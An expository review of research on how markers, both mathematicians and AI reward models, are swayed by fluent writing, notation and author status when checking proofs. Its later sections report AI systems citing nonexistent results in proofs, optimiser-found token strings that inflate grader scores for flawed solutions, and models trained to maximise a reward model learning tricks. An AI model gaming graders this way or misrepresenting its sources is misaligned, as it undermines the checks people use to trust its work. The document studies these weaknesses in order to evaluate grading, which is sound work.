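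A second proposal is that people are less careful when text is easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, a hard-to-read font helped people solve trick problems, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Later attempts to repeat the result failed or succeeded only with selected groups of people, although some related experiments support the idea. This evidence is too weak to recommend that examiners print solutions in a faint typeface to catch more errors.

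People rely less on the feeling of ease when they can judge the matter directly. In one experiment, participants ran on the spot for either 15 seconds or two minutes, then rated their own performance. Among people who rarely exercised, those who had the shorter, easier run thought they had done better. The length of the run made no significant difference among regular exercisers, presumably because they had a better idea of how well they ran. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who can check a step in a few seconds has little need to rely on how easily it reads. The risk of being swayed by fluency should be greater when the check is long, the subject is unfamiliar or the marker is tired.

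### Sums and diagrams

Very little of this research concerns mathematics. One exception is *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008), which reports two experiments on simple sums. The sums used patterns of dots instead of digits, and participants had to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. They accepted more sums when the patterns were symmetrical, whether the sum was right or wrong. This means that the symmetry itself made sums seem correct, since easier counting alone would have led participants to accept fewer of the wrong ones.

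This is a false positive caused by appearance, in a task where the correct answer is always clear. But the participants were in a hurry and had no reasoning to check, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect would remain for a marker with a written proof and ten minutes to read it.

In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed 56 research mathematicians and 58 undergraduates a diagram supporting Young's inequality, which states that the product ab is never larger than the sum of two particular integrals. The diagram shows the product as a rectangle and the integrals as areas that together cover it. Half the conditions also included a paragraph written to describe the diagram without adding any deductive argument.

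Participants then said how strongly the evidence supported the theorem. More than half of those who saw the diagram with the paragraph chose the top answer, that the theorem was "definitely true", compared with fewer than a quarter of those who saw only the diagram. Ten people who saw only the diagram said it gave no useful information, compared with four who also saw the paragraph. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture when words accompany it.

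So prose can make an argument more convincing to experts without adding to the proof. That doesn't mean the prose misled them, because Young's inequality is true and the description of the two areas may have helped them see why the diagram works. A test of over-crediting would need a diagram that seems to prove something false.

Ratings of persuasiveness also differ from marks. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *How persuaded are you?* (2008), identify at least five ways people interpret a request to rate how persuasive an argument is. For example, some people rate the strength of the reasoning, and others rate how likely the conclusion is to be true. Someone who already knows that a theorem is true could therefore rate a bad proof of it as highly persuasive, but give it 2 out of 7 as an examiner.

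### Does notation impress people?

Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. To test this, he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100 (*The nonsense math effect*, 2012). One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. For each participant, one of the two ended with an added sentence that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had taken the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract explained its symbols.

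The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. Half of the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so any difference in quality between the abstracts should roughly cancel out.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
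| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The effect is statistically significant overall and for the humanities, social science and "other" groups. Given the spread of the ratings, the true effect for mathematics, science and technology could be anywhere from about −6 to +3 points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

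Eriksson points out that the experiment doesn't show why the fields differ. Training in mathematics is the obvious reason, but people who choose technical subjects may differ in other ways. The participants were online workers paid 50 cents for about five minutes, and 88% of them had a master's degree rather than a doctorate. No direct replication seems to have been published. The best support comes from a similar 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no more satisfying or even less so.

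The equation in Eriksson's study probably worked as a sign of expertise. Ease of reading cannot explain the result, because an unexplained equation makes an abstract harder to read. Eriksson mentions the related "guru effect", in which people are impressed by what they do not understand. But Reber and Greifeneder cite experiments in which readers thought a writer less intelligent when the style was more complicated. The student's polished claim about squaring could therefore gain credit from a mathematician because it reads smoothly, and from a non-specialist because "equivalence" and "solution set" sound advanced.

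Most people who mark mathematics can read the notation, so they resemble Eriksson's technical group more than his other participants. But his equation was much easier to dismiss than a typical wrong step because, unlike the notation in a plausible error, it had no connection to the surrounding text. Specialists who mark outside their own field may also be closer to the social scientists. QEDBench reduced this risk by giving each expert proofs from their own area.

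School pupils seem to believe that notation earns marks. Healy and Hoyles (2000), as described by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, surveyed a large group of high-attaining secondary pupils. Most would justify a claim to themselves by trying examples, but most chose formal algebra as the argument that would get the best mark from their teacher. The survey doesn't show whether teachers really marked that way, and the pupils may have understood that examples do not prove a general claim. But a pupil who believes algebra earns better marks has a reason to write it even if they can't follow it.

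### Names

An author's status has a large effect on academic reviewers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper with different author information. Of the reviewers who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a little-known researcher's name. Each version drew just over 100 reviews. Judging whether a finance paper's question is important and its methods suitable leaves more room for opinion than judging whether a step in a proof follows.

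School markers may differ a good deal from one another. In the experiment reported in *Discrimination in Grading?*, teachers marked primary-school essays that carried either a Turkish or a German name. The name had a small average effect, which came from a small group of the teachers. Most did not mark differently by name.

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2009) reports three experiments on whether mathematicians judge a proof without regard to its author, as many writers on mathematics say they should. In the first, 190 research mathematicians from Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates rated several kinds of mathematical argument. Only some of the participants learned that an expert was the author.

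In some cases, the expert's name made the argument more persuasive to both researchers and students. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos explain this with a model in which the name matters only if the reader already has some doubt about whether the argument works.

One of their arguments was a picture proof from a book by the Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood. It supports the one-dimensional fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from an interval to itself must map at least one point to itself. Mathematicians who saw Littlewood's name rated the picture almost 20 percentage points more persuasive than those who did not. Undergraduates who saw the name rated it slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant. A typical student wrote that a picture is not a proof, while the researchers tended to ask how easily they could turn the picture into one. The students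 were applying a rule that the name could not affect, whereas the researchers were making a judgment that it could. Here too the theorem is true, so trusting Littlewood led nobody into error.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reports the experiment closest to marking, a set of interviews with nine research mathematicians at one university in the eastern United States. The mathematicians read three short proofs that left out small details, such as the definition of a new variable. They were first told that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and said whether the proofs were correct. They were then told that a student had written the same proofs, and marked them out of ten.

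Most of the nine participants accepted a colleague's proofs but were more critical when the same words came from a student. Eight mentioned the author's experience when explaining their judgments. One said that she read a colleague's proof assuming it was correct, and that if something looked wrong she would suspect the student who had taken the notes. Another was happy for a lecturer to skip a step, because it makes the class think about why the step works.

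The second comment shows why the different treatment may be reasonable. A lecture proof is meant to teach and can leave work for the listener, but an examination answer should show what the student understands. The interview study was also small, and everyone saw the colleague's version first. Most importantly, the proofs had gaps but no false steps. Davies and colleagues therefore show that the author's identity changes how much detail mathematicians demand. Their study could not show whether it also makes mathematicians miss errors, although the one who assumed that her colleague was right would have had less reason to look for them.

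The markers for *The Open Proof Corpus* weren't shown the author's name, which removed it as a cue. The cues in the writing itself are harder to hide.

### Does a confident tone help?

A proof can also sound confident, through phrases such as "clearly" and "it follows at once" or an unqualified statement that squaring "is an equivalence". The "confidence heuristic" is people's habit of taking an adviser's certainty as a sign of knowledge, but psychologists have studied it mostly in forecasts, testimony and everyday advice. The experiments on mathematical arguments varied the author, the accompanying text or the diagram, but not how certain the wording sounded.

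Research on speech offers an indirect comparison. In one experiment that Reber and Greifeneder review, listeners heard trivia statements read aloud, some in a foreign accent. They knew that the experimenter had supplied the statements, so the speakers' knowledge was irrelevant. They still found the accented statements less credible, presumably because accented speech takes more effort to understand, but corrected for this when the researchers pointed out the difficulty. Delivery can therefore affect belief even when it carries no information about the truth. However, the experiment concerns ease of listening rather than confidence, since a hesitant speaker with a clear voice would be easy to follow.

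In mathematics, a confident word might even make markers more suspicious, because an experienced marker may treat "clearly" as a warning that the writer has skipped something. An experimenter could test this by giving half of the markers a wrong step worded with "clearly" and the other half the same step worded with "I think".

### When clear writing is a good sign

Markers have good reason to trust fluent writing, since it is often a sign that the writer has reasoned well. People who understand a topic tend to use its terms correctly, define their variables and put their steps in order. One of the nine mathematicians Davies and colleagues interviewed made this argument about a student who had gone straight from "n² is even" to "n is even". She did not mind the jump because she thought anyone who could write the rest of the proof "wouldn't say it without understanding it". She filled the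 gap with reasoning she believed the student had, and in this case the conclusion was true.

Matched pairs cannot refute this defence, because giving both versions the same content removes the link between clear writing and good reasoning that exists in ordinary work. They show that markers use clarity as a cue, but a marker who does so may still be more accurate on average than one who ignores it. Reber and Greifeneder make a similar point about people's sense of how much they know. Psychologists design experiments to expose its errors, but outside the laboratory it is right more often than not.

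Clear writing can be a useful cue that a step is right. Suppose that 80% of the steps in a class's homework are right, and that 70% of the right steps and 30% of the wrong ones are clearly written. Out of 100 steps, 56 are clear and right and 6 are clear and wrong, so a clear step has a 90% chance of being right. For an unclear step, the chance is 63%. A marker with limited time would do well to spend more of it on the unclear steps.

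Now suppose the solutions come from a writer who makes just as many mistakes but writes every step clearly. A clear step now has only an 80% chance of being right, so a marker who trusts clear steps as much as before will expect about 10 errors in 100 steps when there are 20. Language models come close to this, because they write fluently whether or not the reasoning is sound. So does a student who has memorised the form of a model answer. Reber and Greifeneder give a comparable example from learning. If a student peeks at the back of a flash card, the answer comes to mind easily, but the ease no longer shows that the student has learnt it.

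Even when a student is honest and capable, fluent writing is better evidence of the student's ability than of whether any single step is correct. Good students make mistakes too, and write them in the same notation as everything else. In the solution to √(x+6) = x, the squaring, the factorising and the false claim of equivalence could all come from someone who handles algebra well. The fluency is a reason to expect most of the steps to be right, but it doesn't help the marker find the wrong one.

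The interviewed mathematician's reasoning would fail on that claim. When a student jumps from "n² is even" to "n is even", the marker can supply a valid argument for the step, but a marker who tries to do the same between "x ≥ −6" and "squaring is an equivalence" will find that no argument works, because the conclusion is false.

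## How do mathematicians check a proof, and which errors get past them?

A reader who tries to justify a false step will fail and so find the error. Readers miss errors when they don't try to justify a step, or when they think of their own reason for it and never test the writer's reason. Mathematicians do both, although they are very good at catching clear mistakes in short proofs. They disagree mostly about how much a proof may leave unsaid.

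### What expert readers do

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory. Four were short arguments attributed to students, all for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The other four were harder, and Weber presented them as submissions to a journal. Seven of the eight first checked an argument's structure, mainly by looking at what it assumed. One student argument sets n = 3m in its second line, which assumes the conclusion, and a mathematician rejected it immediately. If the structure was acceptable, they then checked each line.

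The table shows how the mathematicians responded to the 225 assertions they could have questioned.

| Response | Assertions |
|---|---|
| Accepted at once, without comment | 122 |
| Doubted, then accepted after constructing a proof | 15 |
| Doubted, then accepted after an informal argument | 33 |
| Doubted, then accepted after looking at examples | 19 |
| Doubted, then accepted for other reasons | 10 |
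| Rejected | 20 |
| Left undecided | 6 |

Mathematicians doubted a step and then accepted it 77 times, but they settled the doubt with a proof only 15 times. One argument claimed that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. A mathematician worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, said that it seemed fine and moved on. The claim is true, because 3ᵃ is a power of 9 when a is even, but a single example cannot prove it. Seven times, a mathematician used an example more carefully, working through one case and seeing that the reasoning did not depend on the number chosen. Weber suggests that the mathematicians either saw how to turn their examples into a proof or were satisfied that the step was very probably right.

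In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) draw on interviews with nine mathematicians and earlier work to identify two alternatives to reading a proof line by line. A reader can divide the proof into a few large parts and check whether they combine to prove the theorem, or can rely on mathematicians who have already read it. One of Weber's eight participants admitted to skipping the proofs in journal papers when the result seemed convincing. Relying on earlier readers saves a great deal of work, but an error they miss may go undetected for years.

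People cannot report everything they do while reading. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof that Inglis and Alcock analysed most closely, the mathematicians did this especially where a line needed a reason, called a warrant, to connect it to the one before. They were probably looking for warrants, although eye movements show only where people look and not why.

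On average, the mathematicians in this study spent half of their reading time on a proof before they first looked at its last line. They did not first skim for the main idea, although mathematicians often say they do. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so here. The proofs were short, so skimming may be more common with long ones. Still, markers' own accounts of how they read are weak evidence of what they do.

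One of the six proofs contains a plausible error. Its conclusion, that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1, is true. The proof starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Their product plus 4 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and none of them divides it. The next step is the false claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would give a contradiction. A counterexample is 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The rest of the reasoning is sound. All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, while 8 of the 18 undergraduates accepted it. The mathematicians also unanimously rejected the two other proofs with clear mistakes, so they had no false positives in 36 judgments. However, none of these proofs was longer than about ten lines, and the readers knew they were supposed to judge validity.

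*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 95 people, nearly all editors of mathematics journals. They said that referees rarely read a paper line by line, and instead check the places where they expect difficulty and anything that looks suspicious. Referees seldom find plain mistakes, and more often find passages they cannot follow. This approach works well if errors occur where specialists expect them, but a referee may never test a false step that looks routine.

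### Why mathematicians disagree

Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split almost evenly over the three proofs without clear mistakes. Five accepted and seven rejected an argument that goes straight from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". The argument leaves out the theorem that justifies this step, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Weber had used the same argument, and all eight of his participants saw that this theorem would fill the gap. Five still judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said that it depended on what the student's course had already proved. They agreed on the mathematics but not on whether a student may assume a theorem that makes the exercise almost trivial.

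The group split six to six on the calculus proof, which derives the integral of 1/x from the formula for the integral of xᵏ. With a suitable constant of integration, that formula is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches ln x as k approaches −1. The proof relies on unspecified "properties of e", and its last line assumes without comment that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. One mathematician thought the proof was probably valid but contained many hidden assumptions. Another objected that the writer's definition of the logarithm was unclear.

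In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) also used an argument from undergraduate calculus, and asked 109 research mathematicians whether it was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, with applied mathematicians more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a specific fault, while the others had to trust that they had missed nothing. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. If they had simply overlooked the problem, more of them would probably have changed their minds, so they seem to have known about the fault, or recognised it when told, and judged it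 too small to matter.

Six years later, *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found that they largely agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might see them differently.

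Both findings can hold because the arguments differed in how much judgment they required from the reader. Mathematicians agree when a step is plainly false or follows by a standard method, but they disagree about whether a true step can be left unjustified. Even an ordinary-looking argument can contain such a step, as the one about n·n = 3x does.

The number of false positives depends on whether skipped steps count as errors. A mathematician who accepts the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1 has made a mistake, but one who accepts the jump from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" may only be applying a more generous standard. Two experts can therefore disagree about a proof without either having missed anything.

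### From a verdict to a mark

Grading leaves even more room for disagreement. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on more than half of the proofs. They had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led to it. For example, professors may disagree about whether a student who left out a step understands the proof.

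The professors counted fluency among the features of a well-written proof, but gave notation, layout, grammar and punctuation little weight in the score. Good writing could still raise the score indirectly, by persuading a professor that the student could have filled a gap. But one of Weber's participants said that giving every student the benefit of the doubt a colleague would get would make it impossible to finish grading.

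A marker with a fixed rubric answers narrower questions. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2024) used a rubric with seven points for proofs by induction, which establish a first case and then show that each case implies the next. The points include proving the first case, stating the assumption correctly and using it to reach the next case. Members of the research team marked the students' proofs independently and then discussed their disagreements.

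One student tried to prove that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n+1)/2. The student checked the first case, assumed the formula for both x and x + 1, and subtracted one formula from the other to get x + 1, as expected. This is circular, because the formula for x + 1 is what the student had to prove. The rubric let the team give credit for identifying the first case, proving it and breaking down the next step, without accepting the argument as a whole. They withheld the other four points.

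Zhao and colleagues also recruited people to grade the same proofs, and their best automatic grader was more accurate than most of these people. But they measured accuracy as agreement with the research team's marks, and the automatic grader had learned from those marks, separately for each rubric point of each problem. People did not all apply the rubric as its designers did, even though it consisted of seven narrow questions, so some of their errors may have been different readings of the rubric rather than failures to notice bad reasoning.

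### Errors that survive a careful reading

Readers can easily miss an unstated assumption when they know it too well. The step from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" works because 3 is prime. It fails with 4 in place of 3, because 2·2 is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. A student who knows the theorem about primes and a student who believes the step works for every number could write the same line. A mathematician who supplies the theorem automatically will give both students the same credit, although only one has reasoned correctly.

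An invalid reason can also go unnoticed when it leads to a true statement, because a reader may check the statement and never examine the reason. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 would pass such a check, since the fraction does equal 1/4. A famous published example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem is true, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood published the flaw in the proof. Greiffenhagen also cites a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

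Readers may repair some steps without noticing. Weber's participants accepted more than half of the assertions without comment, so we can't tell from their thinking aloud whether they read what was on the page or what they expected to find there. One participant passed over a false statement of his own. While checking that every whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, he described 6 as "2 cubed times 3", which is 24, and went on to the right conclusion. This may have been only a slip of the tongue, but a reader who knows where an argument is going could miss a writer's slip in the same way.

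Testing a false step on an example can also miss the error. For example, the student claims that squaring √(x+6) = x gives an equivalent equation. At x = 3, both sides of the original equation equal 3, so the claim seems to hold. Only −2, the other root of the squared equation, reveals the error. Experts often choose their examples well, but under time pressure they are most likely to think of the easiest one.

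### When the author is an AI

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions are not yet public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions, knowing that an AI had written it but not which one. The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

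The instructions put correctness first, so a comprehensible and correct solution had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however badly written. To limit how much referees could repair on the system's behalf, the editors let them call a mathematical gap minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

The table compares the referees' views of the writing and the mathematics in four solutions. UCLA's system is built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the OpenAI model that the project also tested by itself.

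| Problem and system | Writing | Mathematics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice theory, UCLA | Unmotivated and hard to check line by line | Correct and complete | Essentially flawless |
| Topology, UCLA | Far too long, with an important term undefined | Correct | Minor revisions |
| Computability, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Slightly better than typical human writing | Correct, but important citations missing | Minor revisions |
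| Matroids, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Lucid and readable | Most crucial step missing | Rejected |

The matroid solution got a low grade despite its polished writing, and the correct solutions lost little credit for poor writing. Poor writing did make the correct solutions slower to check. In the topology solution, for example, the referees had to work out what "admissible" meant before they could confirm that the argument was right. These results cannot show whether polished writing hid errors, because the reports contain only the errors that referees found.

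Some of those errors were subtle. In a problem about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to show that the process has at most one stable long-run distribution. It cited a known result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a negligible set. The proof needed the stronger version at this step. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. Like the polished claim about squaring, the step resembles a correct one but gets a condition wrong.

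Citations caused trouble because readers normally trust them. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, but the paper does not contain it. All three referees noticed. A reader who did not look up the citation would have seen a short and apparently complete proof.

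A solution to the matroid problem by another system, ProofCouncil, also depended on a supposedly known fact that was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for ways to prove it, but they did not credit the system with this work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the solution.

A recurring complaint was that AI solutions explained routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Experienced human authors also leave out steps, but usually because they expect the reader to find them easy. Readers who assume the same of an AI proof may fill in a gap where the system had no argument. The First Proof referees were well placed to avoid this because they were specialists who knew where the difficulty lay.

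Models also treat routine matters in detail in much easier mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared these proofs with the ones in Thomas Heath's English translation. About 40% of the references in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The human proofs averaged 314 words, while the models' averages ranged from 375 for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Claude Fable 5.1. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its choice of references hardly changed.

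This style could make errors either easier or harder to find. Inglis and Alcock point out that when a writer states a warrant, the reader only has to judge whether it is valid, not infer it first. That leaves less room for unstated assumptions and unconscious repairs. But longer proofs have more steps to check, and Li and colleagues suggest, without having tested any readers, that frequent references to distant results make a proof harder to follow. Euclid's propositions also leave little room for the worst faults in First Proof, because the models could not cite results from outside the *Elements*. In research mathematics they can, and a page of carefully justified routine steps may make a reader too confident in the one step that rests on a citation.

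## Do AI graders respond to logic or to style?

An AI grader could pass a fluent wrong step for two reasons. It might reward polish, scoring a step higher because it reads like competent mathematics. Or it might fail to check the logic, so that any step without an obvious fault scores well, however it is worded. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current process reward models (PRMs) are "fluency detectors" rather than checkers of reasoning. Its experiments clearly show that PRMs miss errors, but give much less evidence that PRMs reward fluency.

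The two explanations predict different scores. Suppose there are four versions of the student's step about which roots solve √(x+6) = x, each either right or wrong and either plain or polished. The table gives invented scores from three imaginary graders.

| Grader | Right, plain | Right, polished | Wrong, plain | Wrong, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the logic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
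| Rewards polish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Misses the error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A grader may pass a fluent but wrong step because it rewards fluency or because it misses the error. Language models write nearly everything fluently, so a false-positive rate measured on their solutions can't be used to distinguish these two causes. An experimenter has to vary the style and the logic separately.

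### Eight edits to the same solutions

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. They scored the original and edited versions with two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The first four edits in the table change only the style, so they shouldn't affect a good grader's scores. The other four add a fault, create a mismatch with the question or remove the question. The last two columns give the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

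| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | "Divide both sides by 4" gains an explanation of the purpose | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | "Can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | The total comes before the numbers that produce it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
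| Swapped question | A solution about walking to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | The question now says 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption | A solution about remainders suddenly assumes that a and b are both above 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removed question | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The style edits hardly changed the scores. Their average effects were all below 0.05, and the great majority of individual scores moved by less than 0.1. The other edits mostly had larger effects, but these differed greatly between the two PRMs. A false assumption lowered a solution's score by 0.78 on average with the Qwen PRM and by only 0.15 with the Skywork PRM.

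The average drop for Qwen was 0.78, but many solutions lost a full point and many others lost almost nothing. If every score had either dropped by 1 or stayed the same, that average would mean the PRM detected the assumption in 78% of the solutions and missed it in 22%.

The Skywork PRM's weak reaction may be partly reasonable. This PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. If the later steps never use the false assumption, that chance stays high. The Qwen PRM judges whether each step is right, and the researchers used its lowest step score. The gap between 0.78 and 0.15 therefore reflects differences in both what the two PRMs measure and how accurately they measure it.

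### What stability under rewording can show

Both versions of each solution are fluent, so the stable scores don't show whether PRMs detect fluency, though Tiwari and colleagues treat them as part of the case that PRMs do. "Add the initial three numbers together" reads as well as the original wording, so all three imaginary graders would give the two versions the same score. Testing whether a PRM rewards fluency requires a version that reads badly, and none of the eight edits aims to produce one.

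The scores may also have had little room to rise. Changing numbers lowered the Qwen PRM's scores by 0.85 on average, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the researchers reworded those same solutions, no change of style could have raised the average by more than 0.15.

The researchers' checks on the edits may have made the PRMs look slightly more stable than they are. GPT-4o checked that each reworded solution kept the same mathematics, but people inspected only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, and removed those with a problem. GPT-4o compared the two versions but did not check that either was right. In the published example of a wordier step, both versions divide by 4 and conclude that x = 3, but the longer one gives the equation as 8x = 12, which becomes 2x = 3 when divided by 4.

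It is also unclear which PRM detects a swapped question. In the paper's text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, most often by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly leaves the score unchanged. But in the summary table, the average drop is 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, and Skywork's average doesn't fit a usual drop of 0.8. A figure caption also describes the Qwen PRM as missing false assumptions, although its average drop for them was 0.78, by far the larger of the two. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs have opposite blind spots, but this conclusion depends on the result for swapped questions.

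Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that style can raise a score. They used an optimiser to find strings of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems, then tried the strings on eight other solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score on the new solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted mostly of connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. However, the longest strings had little effect on two larger PRMs, raising the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average by only 0.06 and lowering the Qwen PRM's by 0.04. Strings found by an optimiser are also very different from ordinary good writing, as are the tricks that models learned when the researchers trained them to maximise a PRM's score.

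The 2025 workshop version of *Reward Under Attack* concludes more cautiously that PRMs can overlook logical errors when a solution keeps a fluent structure. The results of the eight edits fit this conclusion better, although they don't show that the fluent structure causes PRMs to miss the errors.

### Filler in place of reasoning

*FluffInjector* tests whether a grader notices that a needed step is missing. Each problem comes with a complete solution and an altered copy, in which remarks such as "Let's slow down and check our negatives here" replace 25–40% of the steps. The copy has the same number of steps and the same final answer. GPT-4.1 passed 37.4% of the altered solutions.

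The researchers also fine-tuned their own grader, SmartRM, to follow the logic from one step to the next. It passed only 2.7% of the altered solutions and judged 97.3% of all solutions correctly. If the test contained equal numbers of complete and altered solutions, SmartRM rejected about 2.8% of the complete ones, so it was not just rejecting everything.

Both explanations can account for GPT-4.1's mistakes. A grader that rewards polish would accept filler because it reads smoothly, and one that looks only for false statements would accept it because it makes no mathematical claim. The correct final answer may also have made the judge more likely to accept the filler. Or the judge may have filled in the missing steps itself, as some mathematicians do when a proof jumps from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n", though that would be lenient when a quarter or more of the steps are missing.

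SmartRM's error rate may be low because it learned to follow the argument, or because it learned to recognise typical filler phrases. Adding filler to a complete solution would help distinguish these explanations. A grader that follows the argument should still pass the solution, while one that reacts to the phrases would reject it.

### Consistency without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, propose that reward models' scores depend on whether a solution is internally consistent, but hardly on whether it answers the question. They had reward models choose the best of several solutions after removing the question, replacing it with another, or cutting some of the steps. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over four sets of problems. The Skywork PRMs chose from 16 solutions and the Llama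 models from 8.

| What the grader saw | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Skywork PRM, 7B | Llama PRM, 8B | Llama outcome reward model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| No question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| First steps cut | 65.5% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| Last steps cut | 64.6% | 64.5% | 29.7% | 32.6% |
| Wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 23.2% | 24.0% |
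| No grader, one solution | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The Skywork PRMs performed almost as well when the question was removed. The Llama models lost two or three points of their eight-to-ten-point gains. The graders may still be checking the reasoning, because a solution usually repeats the facts it needs. For example, anyone who reads that Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, making 6 miles a day, can check the sum without seeing the question.

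A grader can detect some errors only if it has the question. If the student's solution starts from x + 6 = x², a grader without the original equation, √(x+6) = x, can't tell that −2 fails. A PRM that makes little use of the question would probably miss this error even when given the question.

When given the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no grader. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reward models depend on the question and solution matching, but every solution now answered the wrong question, so even a perfect grader would have had no reason to prefer one to another. The smaller Skywork PRM kept about half of its advantage, which suggests that it judged the solutions largely without using the question. The larger one kept only about a tenth. The differences for the Skywork PRMs are small, and some may be due to chance.

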